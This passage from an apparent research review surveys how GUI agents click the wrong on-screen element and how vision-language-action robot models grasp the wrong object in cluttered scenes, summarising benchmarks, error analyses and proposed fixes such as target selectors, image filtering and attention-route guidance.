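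Other models gained less from the distractor training. Compared with ordinary training, chosen examples and contrastive losses together raised the average score on three benchmarks by 3.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 2.3 for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, and 1.7 for InternVL3.5-8B.

### Naming a target by its position

Instructions in most benchmarks name the target directly, as in "click the Submit button". Wang and colleagues tested instructions that give only the target's position relative to another element, as in "click the button above 'Email'". They took 390 steps from saved web pages and wrote both kinds of instruction for each. They also rendered every page in four ways: unchanged, with a different style and order of buttons, with smaller text, and at 70% zoom. Reviewers removed any step whose instruction could mean more than one element.

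| Model | Named directly | Named by position | Named directly, 70% zoom | Named by position, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |

Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points when the instruction identified the target by position instead of by name, and the zoom lowered it by another 3 to 8. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did better than its parent Qwen2.5-VL-7B when the instruction named the target, but worse when the instruction gave a position. Its extra training on screens may have made it better at matching names but worse at spatial relations.

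An instruction such as "click the button above 'Email'" names a distractor, so a model that searches for the named text will end up at "Email". Wang and colleagues describe a similar error with direct instructions, in which a model told to click the "First Name" textbox clicked the label instead of the field below it. They don't report how many of the position errors landed on the named element, which would show whether the models misunderstand the relation or ignore it.

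Writing out its reasoning first helped UI-TARS-1.5-7B with positions, narrowing the gap between the two kinds of instruction from 63 points to 49. Reasoning lowered GTA1-7B's accuracy in every condition, possibly because its developers had trained it to output only coordinates. In one failed attempt with reasoning, a model told to click a "Verizon" image wrote that the image was at the bottom of the product details, then clicked an unrelated image at the bottom of the screen.

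Wang and colleagues attribute the zoom result to memorised positions, because they saw models click where the target had been before the page shrank. Target size could also explain part of it. An element at 70% zoom has 49% of its original area, so a click with the same small offset is more likely to miss.

Changing the page's style had almost no effect on average accuracy, but it changed the outcome of 698 of 4,680 predictions. Of these, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. An agent that handles a page correctly today may fail after a redesign, even if its benchmark score stays the same.

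### A failed attempt at retraining

Wang and colleagues then tried to fix these weaknesses by training UI-TARS-1.5-7B on altered pages. They used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original model and training small added matrices. They chose a low rank, which keeps these matrices small, so they trained only 0.042% as many parameters as the model has.

None of the training sets improved accuracy on average. With 6,500 examples, overall accuracy barely changed, though the set with smaller text and 70% zoom lowered accuracy by about 3 points on one kind of test. With 25,000 examples, accuracy on zoomed pages with direct instructions fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. Ordinary training data from existing collections didn't help either, which suggests the altered pages weren't the only problem.

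ConClick also used LoRA, with only 8,584 examples, but it improved accuracy. It used a rank eight times as high, started from a different model, and added losses aimed at particular distractors. Any of these could explain the different result. Wang and colleagues say their experiment rules out only the default recipe. GTA1-7B's better handling of positions is some evidence that reinforcement learning with a reward for correct clicks helps, although its developers also changed the training data.

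### Seventeen descriptions of one element

In *Do GUI Grounders Truly Understand UI Elements?*, Jandial, Li and colleagues (2026) chose one element in each of 100 Windows screenshots, deliberately picking elements that were easy to confuse with others. They collected 1,712 valid descriptions, or about 17 per element. Some described the element's appearance, others its position, and others both. GPT-4.1 wrote and checked the descriptions before people reviewed them.

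The tests covered 12 models, including Operator, the computer-use agent that OpenAI released in January 2025. In one variation, a clear description was altered with spelling mistakes, synonyms or a new phrasing. In the other, the whole screenshot appeared in a smaller window over a desktop background.

| Model | Varied descriptions | Clear description, altered wording | Smaller window |
|---|---|---|---|
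| Operator | 13.5% | 3.0% | 33.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 20.6% | 2.5% | 38.9% |
| UGround-V1-7B | 22.6% | 1.3% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 28.4% | 2.7% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.2% | 4.8% | 73.1% |
| Jedi-7B | 77.4% | 7.6% | 87.9% |

*Share of clicks outside the target.*

Most models handled reworded descriptions well but often missed when the description used different facts about the element. The miss rate rose as descriptions became less specific, and was highest when they gave only a position. This matches the result from *GUI-Perturbed* on different software.

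With the screenshot cropped tightly around the target and its neighbours, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's miss rate rose to 33.2% and Operator's stayed about the same at 14.0%. ReClick's crops may have worked better because they cover more of the screen and keep more of the context that a description refers to.

Jandial and colleagues also built a system that automatically searches for correct descriptions that make a given model fail. The descriptions it found for UGround-V1-7B also caused UI-TARS-1.5-7B to miss 34% of the time and Operator 12.5%. The models therefore have some weaknesses in common, as the shared distractors would suggest, but far from all.

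### Lookalike icons

Zhang, Jing and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, tested confusion between similar icons more directly. Their benchmark, GUI-HalluBench, has 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese examples. About 40% pair the target with a distractor similar in appearance or meaning, such as a "Tennis" icon near one for "Table Tennis". In the rest, the requested element doesn't exist.

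On the lookalike examples in English, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 62.2% of the time and GUI-Owl-7B 66.0%. The closed models did worse. GPT-4o scored 47.2%, Claude Computer Use 48.1% and Gemini 2.0 50.7%, but all three are several generations old. The researchers didn't test the same models on matching screens without the lookalike, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the resemblance. The scoring also doesn't record whether a wrong answer landed on the lookalike.

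Prompting Qwen3-VL-8B to list every element on the screen before choosing one raised its score from 62.2% to 65.3%. Further training on about 1.2 million examples from public collections and only 10,000 from the new data on confusing or missing elements raised it to 69.1%, so the gain from training can't be credited to the new data alone.

### Stacked windows

Real desktops often have several overlapping windows. In *WinDeskGround*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2026) built artificial desktops from 585 screenshots of single windows, with 1,356 instructions. They could then vary the number of windows, how much of the target was visible, and how closely other windows resembled the one containing the target.

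Having more windows open did not, by itself, reduce accuracy much. UGround, UI-TARS and InfiGUI, the three best of the five open models, still had accuracies between 70% and 80% with 12 windows open. Covering the target had a much larger effect, with accuracy dropping from above 75% to below 20% when only 30% to 50% of the target was visible.

Adding more windows with similar content also made little difference, but the researchers had placed these windows behind the target, so a model could often succeed by preferring whatever was in front. In one case, UGround still failed. It had to click the "Like" button in a video player at the front, but it clicked an identical icon in the background.

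Combining the difficulties had a severe effect, as the results for InfiGUI show.

| Level | Windows | Target visible | InfiGUI's accuracy | Targets marked correctly | More than one valid target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4–6 | 80–90% | 61.6% | 98.4% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 6–9 | 70–80% | 44.9% | 97.4% | 9.4% |
| 4 | 8–12 | 50–70% | 21.4% | 91.6% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 10–15 | 30–50% | 10–11% | 79.6% | 15.4% |

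The benchmark becomes less reliable at the harder levels. At level 5, a fifth of the targets have a badly placed bounding box, and some instructions fit several elements. These faults are too small to explain why accuracy falls from over 80% on a single window to about 10%, but they make the exact figure for level 5 uncertain. In real use, an agent could also bring the right window to the front before clicking, which this test doesn't allow.

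### What is known about frontier models

Scores on clicking benchmarks have risen quickly. Wang and colleagues cite results of up to 80.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, well above the score of any model in *CONCLICK*. *VenusBench-GD* (2025) found that general-purpose models now match or surpass models built specifically for screens.

However, published scores are hard to compare. LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro* page lists scores for 20 models and marks none as verified. Four studies report scores of 40.8%, 42.0%, 49.7% and 61.6% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B on this benchmark. A laboratory's own score may therefore depend on its prompt, image resolution or use of zooming as much as on the model.

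The findings about wrong elements come almost entirely from smaller models. Zhang and colleagues measured element error rates and shared distractors only for models with seven or eight billion parameters, and used Gemini 3.5 Flash only to review examples. The experiments with positions, zoom and stacked windows included no commercial agents. Operator and the closed models in GUI-HalluBench are commercial, but they date from 2024 and early 2025.

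Larger models would probably make fewer of these errors, since the bigger Qwen2.5-VL and UGround models that Jandial and colleagues tested missed less often than their smaller versions. But the remaining errors may be no less harmful. As Qwen3-VL-8B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro improved from 54.7% to 72.4%, the share of its errors that hit another element rose from 75% to 94%. If frontier models follow the same pattern, they will miss less often, but nearly all their misses will hit another element.

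## How clutter leads robots to the wrong object

Unlike an on-screen button, which does no harm unless the agent clicks it, an object on a table can make a robot fail even if the robot never reaches for it. The object may hide the target, block the arm or leave the gripper too little room. A low success rate in clutter is therefore weak evidence that a robot chose the wrong object. Some robot designs make it easier than others for an observer to check which object the robot chose.

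### Where each design chooses its target

A modular robot divides the work among separate programs. *Adaptive Vision-Language Grasping via Composable Foundation Priors and Generalizable Grasp Synthesis* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AdaRoboVLG. A language model works out what the instruction requires, and an image model called SAM3 outlines the object to grasp. Other software proposes places to make contact, each with an approach direction and a grasp width. A planner then turns these into hand positions and picks the one that should hold the object most securely.

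The outline shows which object the robot has selected. If the user asked for a spoon and the outline surrounds a screwdriver, an observer can see the error before the arm moves. The planner won't correct the error, because it only searches for a stable grasp on whatever object it is given.

A VLA turns images and an instruction directly into movement without producing such an outline, so an observer has to infer which object it chose from where the gripper goes. The choice is clearly wrong if the gripper closes on the screwdriver, but it is hard to tell what the VLA chose if the gripper stops halfway across the table.

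AdaRoboVLG succeeded in 83.3% of 510 real-world trials in cluttered scenes, using 102 everyday objects, but that figure depends on how well it held the objects as well as whether it chose the right ones.

### A clutter score from two views

Counting objects is a crude way to measure clutter, since three tall objects around the target can cause more trouble than ten small ones at the edge of the table. Rasouli and colleagues, whose simulated robot grasped the screwdriver, used feature congestion, a measure from research on human vision. It combines how much colour, contrast and orientation vary within an image, at several scales. A table covered with varied objects scores higher than a bare one.

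A single camera can miss objects that stand behind others, so the researchers calculated the score for both the robot's own view and a view from directly above, then combined the two into "dual-view feature congestion". The robot's view shows what the model has to interpret, and the view from above shows how much room the arm has.

The score is better suited to predicting a scene's general difficulty than whether a robot will choose the wrong object. It doesn't depend on the instruction, so a scene gets the same score whether the user asks for the spoon or the can. It also rises with variety, but the object most likely to be mistaken for the target is often one that resembles it. Several green cans around a green target might raise the score less than a collection of brightly coloured toys would, yet be easier to confuse with the target.

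### Five robot models in 6,000 scenes

To build the test scenes, Rasouli and colleagues took six standard tasks, such as picking up a Coke can or putting a carrot on a plate, from a realistic simulator. They added 1 to 12 objects chosen at random from a set of 61 household items, leaving out any that would make the instruction ambiguous. They also kept a gap around the target and discarded scenes in which more than half of the target was hidden. They then sampled 6,000 scenes evenly across levels of clutter.

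| Model | Success, original scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Success without touching a distractor | Scenes with a collision | Scenes where it failed to grasp the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74.3% | 48.0% | 10.2% | 87.2% | 39.5% |
| π0 | 71.1% | 47.0% | 9.3% | 84.0% | 28.7% |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7% | 24.0% | 8.4% | 68.4% | 44.4% |
| OpenVLA | 53.3% | 26.2% | 7.0% | 59.0% | 28.2% |
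| Octo | 17.3% | 11.7% | 1.1% | 86.7% | 43.9% |

*All columns after the first success rate refer to cluttered scenes. Octo and OpenVLA ran only the tasks that matched their training data.*

Success rates fell by about 24 points for π0, 26 for CogACT and 35 for SpatialVLA. They generally fell as the clutter score rose, with some irregularities at higher scores. Adding distractors also lowered success rates until there were about five, after which the rates stayed roughly stable.

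CogACT, π0 and SpatialVLA did not always fail in the same scenes. At least one of them succeeded in about 67% of scenes, while the best single model succeeded in only 48%. But some scenes were hard for all three, since at least one model would have succeeded in about 79% of scenes if their failures had been independent. A robot could benefit from using a second model if it had some way to tell which model was right.

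### Which failures were wrong choices

Rasouli and colleagues report that wrong-object grasps were common among the failures to reach the target, but they give no separate count. The other measurements help narrow down how often the arm grasped the wrong object.

Collision rates are a poor measure of how often a robot chooses the wrong object, because any contact with a distractor counts as a collision. π0 collided with a distractor in 84% of scenes, but about four-fifths of its successes also involved a collision, so touching the wrong object often meant only that the arm had brushed past it.

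The rate of failing to grasp the target gives a rough upper limit on how often a robot ends with the wrong object without ever having held the right one. Taken literally, the rate covers scenes where the arm never reached the target, picked up something else, or lost its grip. On that reading, the limit for π0 is 28.7% of scenes. π0 failed in 53% of scenes overall, so many of its failures came after it had grasped the target correctly.

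The published success figures for occlusion, where one object hides part of another, appear to be shares of all scenes rather than success rates for each condition. For π0, the figures are 0.346 with the target fully visible and 0.124 with it partly hidden, which add up to its overall success rate of 0.470. The pairs for three of the other models also add up to their overall rates, apart from rounding. Readers therefore can't compare the two figures without knowing how many scenes had a partly hidden target.

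The exception is OpenVLA, whose figure for hidden targets is 0.920, far above its overall rate of 0.262. This is almost certainly a misprint for 0.092, which would make the two figures consistent.

Success fell steeply until about 20% of the target was hidden and then levelled off for most models, although SpatialVLA's success fell to zero at the highest level of occlusion. Occlusion can cause a robot to choose the wrong object by covering the details that identify the target, but it can also make the right object harder to grasp. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

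Some wrong choices had little to do with resemblance. One robot had to fetch a green, cylindrical can of 7UP but grasped a blue, box-shaped tin of Spam. In another failure, which was not a selection error, a robot repeatedly grasped and released the correct can of Pepsi without lifting it.

Rasouli and colleagues also measured how close the gripper came to the target in trials where it failed to reach it. CogACT usually came close, while π0's nearest points were more scattered, some over half a metre away. They take this as a sign that π0 is more prone to target confusion. That is plausible, but an arm that hits something or stalls can also stop that far away.

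### A real arm and more varied training

For tests on a real arm, the researchers trained π0 further on 42 demonstrations, without distractors, of each of four skills: picking, moving, stacking and putting. They then ran 216 trials with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 distractors on the table. Success again fell as the clutter score rose, and the robot sometimes mistook a distractor for the target even when there was only one.

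They also trained a version with 45 extra demonstrations per skill, all with distractors, arranged differently from the test scenes.

| Measure on the real arm | Trained without distractors | With added distractor demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 47% | 65% |
| Success without a collision | 33% | 48% |
| Scenes with a collision | 38% | 27% |
| Scenes where it failed to grasp the target | 29% | 23% |

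Cluttered demonstrations may have taught the robot to ignore distractors. However, the second version also had about twice as many demonstrations, so some of the gain could come from the additional data. A comparison with 45 more demonstrations on a clear table would separate the effect of clutter from the effect of more data. Even with the new data, the robot failed in about a third of the trials, which took place in a laboratory with a fixed set of distractor types.

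### Counting grasps of the wrong object

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures wrong choices more directly. Its Distractor Grasp Rate is the share of grasp attempts that the robot directs at an invalid object:

Distractor Grasp Rate = grasp attempts at invalid objects / all grasp attempts

The Distractor Grasp Rate leaves out trials in which the robot does nothing or abandons the movement. Suppose a robot grasps the right object in 6 of 20 trials, a distractor in 4, and freezes in the other 10. Its rate is 4/10, or 40%, although it grasped a distractor in only 20% of trials. A robot that freezes whenever it is unsure could have a low rate and still be of little use. The element error rate for screen agents, by contrast, divides by all predictions.

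In the main test, the robot had to tidy a simulated office desk by clearing away rubbish, such as crumpled napkins and cans, and leaving useful things like a computer mouse or an intact mug. Every layout was new to the robot, so reaching for a familiar place would not help. All three models tested, π0.5, GR00T-N1.6 and Being-H0.5, had substantial Distractor Grasp Rates. The problem therefore persists in models newer than most of those Rasouli and colleagues tested.

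A simpler test replaced a red apple with a red block in the same place. The models often grasped the block, but π0.5 rejected it in 85% of trials. These grasps show that colour and position can be enough to trigger a grasp, but they aren't target selection errors, because the apple wasn't there to choose. π0.5 did much worse at the crowded desk, so rejecting one lookalike on a clear table is a poor predictor of choosing well on a cluttered one.

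One proposed cause is a lack of visual detail. VLAs often shrink the camera image to 224 by 224 pixels so they can react quickly. In a separate experiment, a small VLM trained on both robot data and ordinary image data scored 29.5 on a test of locating things in still images, but 7.5 when it received only a single 224-pixel image. This makes the explanation plausible, but the experiment didn't use the three robot models or measure grasping, so it doesn't show that low resolution caused the wrong grasps at the desk.

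### A wrong choice carried out well

In simulation, *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate program to choose the target object for an existing VLA, which might otherwise choose badly. A detector called Grounding DINO finds the candidate objects, and a VLM chooses among them when the detections are uncertain or ambiguous. The software stores the choice as a "target lock" and includes it in the instruction to the VLA. If the arm then stalls or heads for something else, the software can revise the lock or hand control to a simple controller that moves the gripper straight to the locked object.

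In one failure, the robot had to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box and place it on a plate. The detector found the candidate bowls, but the VLM chose the one next to the ramekin, a small baking dish. The controller then moved to that bowl and grasped it successfully, so the only error was the VLM's choice.

The system's progress measures could not reveal this error. During a pick, they track whether the gripper is getting closer to the locked object and whether that object moves with the gripper after it closes. Both measures can look perfect when the system has locked onto the wrong bowl. The software also checks whether the locked object fits the instruction, but that check did not prevent this mistake. It depends on interpreting "next to the cookie box" correctly, which the selector had failed to do.

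In another failure, the VLM chose the correct bowl, but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it. The record of which object the system locked onto shows whether the selector or the grasp needs improvement.

The VLA can move toward the wrong object even after the selector has locked onto the right one. In one successful run, the selector chose the right bowl with a stated confidence of 0.95, and the VLA began to move. About 40 steps later, the monitor reported that the arm was approaching the wrong object. The controller took over and completed the task.

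Li and colleagues tested the system on altered versions of familiar tasks. When they changed the objects' positions in one set of tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 0% of the time alone and 93.4% with FIT-MAC. In another set, where the robot had to tell objects apart by their spatial relations, the same kind of change resulted in 0% success alone and 40.2% with FIT-MAC. Much of the benefit came from the controller. Without its corrections, the average success rate over all conditions fell from 78.7% to 54.7%, while removing target correction lowered it only to 73.5%. Target selection still matters, because the controller needs a target from the selector.

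The extra control can also lower success rates. When the task changed in the spatial set, π0.5 succeeded in 25% of trials with the full system but in 47% without the controller's corrections. One possible reason is that the controller carried out the selector's mistakes more reliably than the VLA would have. In tests with altered objects, π0.5 succeeded 98% of the time alone and 92% with FIT-MAC.

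### Hiding the distractors

Changing the VLA's instruction leaves every distractor in its camera images. Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, remove the distractors from the images instead. Their system, OBEYED-VLA, uses one camera behind the robot and another on its wrist:

1. An image model outlines every object in both views.
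2. A VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, reads the instruction and lists the objects the task needs, such as the ketchup and the bin.
3. Software numbers the outlines in the main view, and the VLM picks the numbers that match the list.
4. The VLM receives cut-out pictures of those objects and finds the same objects in the wrist view, where the unusual angle makes them harder to recognise.
5. Software blanks out everything else and replaces the colours with estimated depth, which preserves the objects' shapes.
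6. The VLA receives these filtered images and moves the arm.

The researchers trained the VLAs on 2,000 demonstrations with eight grocery objects. Each demonstration had only one object on the table, beside the bin. They then tested the system on a real arm with up to seven distractors, running 100 trials for each model and setting.

With no distractors, every model succeeded at least 80% of the time. With more distractors, the success rates of the ordinary versions of π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 fell below 10%. The two versions of OBEYED-VLA stayed above 90% with one distractor and around 80% with seven.

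The training data made this a hard test for the ordinary models, because when the table holds a single object, a robot can succeed by grasping whatever is there, without using the object's name. With seven distractors, a random choice would find the target one time in eight, or 12.5%, and the ordinary models did no better. The comparison shows that filtering the images can make up for a lack of cluttered demonstrations. It leaves open whether a VLA can learn to handle clutter, and the real-arm results of Rasouli and colleagues suggest that such demonstrations help.

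Tests with parts of the system removed show where the gain came from:

| Images that π0 received | Familiar objects among distractors | Object named by position | New objects with four distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Colour, filtered separately in each view | 71% | 37% | 57% |
| Depth, filtered separately in each view | 69% | 43% | 69% |
| Colour, with wrist view matched to main view | 83% | 70% | 70% |
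| Depth, with wrist view matched to main view | 85% | 73% | 78% |

*Success rates. The last row is the full system.*

Hiding the distractors was enough to raise success with familiar objects from 5% to 71%. Matching the two views mattered most for instructions such as "place the left object in the bin", which are hard to apply to the wrist view because it may not show the whole row of objects. Depth helped mainly with new objects, whose colours and labels the VLA had not seen in training.

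These results also fit the idea that small images cause some wrong choices. The VLM selects the target from images of 720 by 540 pixels, and the software shrinks them to 224 by 224 only after removing the distractors. The VLA then needs only enough detail to grasp the object, not to tell it from its neighbours.

With filtering, each planning cycle took 0.78 seconds, compared with 0.15 for π0 alone. Vo and colleagues reduced the average time for a whole task to 29.8 seconds, about 13% longer than with π0 alone, by running some steps in parallel and repeating the selection only when the visible objects changed.

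### New errors from a separate selector

A separate selector can make its own mistakes before the VLA receives an image. In dense clutter, the outlining software may merge two neighbouring objects into one. If another object partly covers the target, the outline may include both. Vo and colleagues found this most often in the main camera's view, and a clear wrist view did not always prevent the VLA from moving badly.

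A wrong selection is also harder to recover from. A VLA that sees the whole table may start towards the wrong object and then change course, but if the selector has chosen the wrong bottle, the filtered images no longer contain the right one. The system selects the object in the main view once, at the start of the task, and then tracks it, so a wrong choice can last until the task ends. If the system matches the wrong object in the wrist view, the VLA may receive two different targets at once.

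Blanking out the distractors also hides obstacles that are still on the table. In the simulated scenes, π0 touched at least one distractor 84% of the time even when all of them were visible. Vo and colleagues suggest that depth information could also help the arm avoid collisions, but leave this to future work.

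## Why a robot can locate the requested object and reach for another

When Li and colleagues changed the positions of objects in one set of familiar tasks, OpenVLA on its own failed every time. The robot may have been unable to find the objects in their new places, which would call for better perception. It may also have located them while something else determined where the arm went, which would call for a stronger link between perception and movement. Three groups of researchers have studied failures like this and disagree about what sends the arm to the wrong object.

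### Two changes that separate the explanations

All three groups used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Researchers usually train models on demonstrations of these tasks, then test them on the same tasks with the objects shifted by amounts too small to notice. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argued in *LIBERO-PRO* that a model can score above 90% on such a test by memorising movements. They built a harder version that changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the requested task, or the surroundings.

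Success fell to zero when the target was more than about 0.2 units from its usual position for OpenVLA and π0, and more than about 0.4 units for π0.5. In another test, the robot received random letters instead of an instruction and still fetched the salad dressing, as it had in the demonstrations for that scene. Random letters can't identify an object, so the scene must have prompted the movement. But this test doesn't show what triggers a memorised movement when the instruction makes sense.

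Two of the LIBERO-PRO changes help explain why this happens. The Position change swaps the places of the requested object and another object but keeps the instruction. The Task change keeps the scene but requests something else. Suppose the soup always stood at place A in the soup demonstrations, and the butter always stood at place B in the butter demonstrations. These are their training places.

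| What the robot follows | Soup moved to C, request still "soup" | Soup's usual scene with butter at C, request now "butter" |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Goes to A | Goes to A |
| The instruction's training place | Goes to A | Goes to B |
| The requested object | Goes to C | Goes to C |

Moving the object shows whether the robot follows it, but can't distinguish between the other two explanations. Requesting a different object distinguishes all three, as long as A, B and C are different places.

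Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) report in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the code first released for the Task change took the instruction from a file name. The robot received the old instruction while the software scored the new task, so even a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. Scores from the uncorrected code are therefore weak evidence about whether robots ignore language. With the fault fixed, a scripted program that knew where everything was completed 90 of 100 trials on one set of tasks, while π0.5 succeeded in 11%. Position tests were unaffected because their instructions don't change.

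### Where six models reached

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang and colleagues applied both changes to six VLAs and recorded where the gripper first closed. They used five LIBERO tasks in which the three places differ when the request changes.

| Model | Object moved: closed at its training place | Object moved: closed on the object | New request: closed at the scene's usual place | New request: closed at the instruction's training place | New request: closed on the object |
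|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 0% | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 99.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 60.5% | 21% | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

*Shares of 200 trials per test, or 100 for OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA. The remaining closes were elsewhere.*

Five of the models behaved almost identically when the object moved, but they split into two groups when given new requests. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and usually SmolVLA went where the scene's original task had taken them, which Zhang and colleagues call a scene shortcut. The instruction did change where the π models moved the arm, but they mostly moved it to where the newly requested object had stood in its own demonstrations, which the researchers call an instruction shortcut.

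π0.5 is the least uniform of the six. It reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials, so it could sometimes use the object's current position. It also followed the scene in 18% of trials with a new request, so one model can have both shortcuts.

### The object's name and its new position

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models could still locate a moved object by measuring attention from the tokens of the object's name to patches of the main camera's image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of π0.5's attention from the name that fell on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, attention on the object was 6.4 times the average for an image patch when the instruction named it, but only 1.3 times the average when the instruction named a different object, so the objects weren't drawing attention by their appearance alone.

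For four of the other models, the corresponding figure was between 0.8 and 1.5. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all started from the VLM PaliGemma, whose name attention follows moved objects. π0.5 still had this ability after its general robot training, but the other two had lost it before any training on LIBERO demonstrations. A model can therefore make the same wrong reach whether or not it has located the object.

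As with screen agents, attention on the right object doesn't show that information about the object affects the action. π0.5 might locate the bottle without using its location, or it might use the location but be influenced more strongly by something else, so that the arm moves elsewhere.

### Blocking two routes

An instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. On the image route, information passes from the instruction tokens to the image tokens, and then to the action tokens, which represent the movement being generated. On the direct route, information passes straight from the instruction tokens to the action tokens.

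Zhang and colleagues blocked each route by setting the attention weights along it to zero in every layer, without changing the image or the instruction. If π0.5 did not use the object's location, blocking the image route should leave the number of correct reaches unchanged. If the direct route pulled the arm away from the object, blocking that route should increase the number of correct reaches.

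| Routes left open in π0.5 | First closed on the moved object | First closed at its training place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Direct route only | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Image route only | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Neither | 4 | 86 | 8 |

*Counts from 200 trials in each row.*

Closing the image route reduced correct reaches from 29 to 0, while closing the direct route raised them to 64. π0.5 therefore uses the object's location, but the direct route often overrides it. The additional correct reaches depend on the image route, since only 4 remained with both routes closed.

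The counts understate how often the arm reached the object. In two of the five tasks, the moved object was where the robot had learned to fetch other things, so the researchers didn't count reaches there, but they still included those 80 trials in the total of 200. In the other 120 trials, π0.5 reached the object 24% of the time with both routes open and 53% of the time with only the image route open. The uncounted reaches also explain how the robot could complete the task in 81 trials with only 64 counted reaches.

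In another experiment, the task was to fetch the orange juice, but the action tokens could receive a different instruction from the image tokens. When the action tokens received an instruction for a second object, the gripper first closed where that object had been in training in 16 of 50 trials. This never happened when they received the orange juice instruction or no instruction. The result is fairly direct evidence that the direct route carries remembered locations, although the experiment covered only two tasks.

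In the last row of the table, both routes are closed, so the instruction can't influence the movement. The gripper still closed at the object's training place in 86 of 200 trials, so some of π0.5's habit must come from the scene or from a general tendency to reach for familiar positions. Blocking attention may also make the model behave abnormally, so 86 is only a rough measure of that part of the habit.

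With either route closed, π0 made no correct reaches in the 200 trials, which fits its poor name attention. Ordinary tests would not have revealed any of this. When every object was in its usual place, π0.5 reached the right one in 199 of 200 trials even without the direct route, because the object was where it had been in training.

### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned this finding into a correction called Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), which needs no further training. At each of the ten steps in which π0.5 refines a draft movement, it calculates a velocity, v, which sets how to change the draft. PSG calculates the velocity twice more, with one route blocked each time, and subtracts:

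v_g = v − (velocity when the main camera's image tokens can't read the object names)

v_d = v − (velocity when the action tokens can't read the instruction)

The first difference is the effect of grounding and the second is the effect of the direct route. PSG then replaces v with

ṽ = v + a·v_g − b·v_d

where a sets how much to strengthen grounding and b how much of the direct effect to remove.

In an invented example, the training place lies along the x axis and the moved object along the y axis. The original velocity, v = (1, 0), points straight towards the training place. Let v_g = (−0.4, 0.6), v_d = (0.8, −0.3) and a = b = 1. Adding a·v_g to v gives (0.6, 0.6), which points halfway between the two directions. Subtracting b·v_d then gives (−0.2, 0.9), which points almost straight at the object.

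With a = 5 and b = 1, PSG raised the share of trials in which π0.5 first closed on the right object from 22.0% to 52.6% on ten LIBERO tasks with the requested object moved. Task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original tasks, success fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the settings partly on trials that also appear in this test. The gain was similar on trials that shared neither a task nor a starting arrangement with those used to choose the settings, where the share that first closed on the right object rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

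The average combines very different results for different objects. π0.5 alone never reached the moved milk in 50 trials, but with PSG it did so in 46. PSG made no difference for the salad dressing, the ketchup or the barbecue sauce. The barbecue sauce's name drew little more attention to it than other names did, so PSG had hardly any grounding to strengthen. PSG also barely helped π0, which reached the right object in 6 of 500 trials.

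Distance matters too, as a separate test with a bowl, cream cheese and a wine bottle shows.

| Distance the target moved | Reached: π0.5 alone → with PSG | Completed: π0.5 alone → with PSG |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 100% → 100% | 47.5% → 85% |
| 20–30 cm | 55% → 100% | 57.5% → 75% |
| Over 30 cm | 24% → 50% | 6% → 13% |

For the farthest targets, Zhang and colleagues also replaced v_g with a push in the true direction of the object. The robot then reached 81% of the targets but completed only 18% of the tasks, so choosing the right object was not the only difficulty. The same was true in LIBERO's Spatial tasks, which use identical bowls: after the Position change, π0.5 first closed on the right bowl in 90% of trials but completed the task in only 45%.

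PSG takes about 0.25 seconds to plan each short movement, compared with 0.16 for π0.5 alone. All the tests were in simulation.

### Accurate movements towards the wrong object

Chen and colleagues studied the same failures by looking at what the robot did when it didn't perform the requested task. They ran π0.5 through 381 trials with altered instructions or scenes, and an annotator compared each trial with the demonstrations.

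| What the robot did | Trials |
|---|---|
| Followed the original task's behaviour | 200 |
| Performed another demonstrated task | 59 |
| Mixed parts of familiar tasks | 5 |
| Did what the change required, or nearly | 101 |
| Made no coherent movement | 16 |

The robot followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of the 381 trials (the first three rows). In one trial, it had to put a plate on the cabinet but neatly placed a bowl there, as it had learned to do. A second annotator labelled 117 of the trials and agreed in 91% of them on whether the behaviour was a familiar one. The trials include two kinds of change that a familiar behaviour could handle correctly, such as moving the target by 10 cm. Excluding these leaves 291 trials and raises the share to 87%. GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from a different developer, followed a familiar behaviour in 73% of the same 381 trials.

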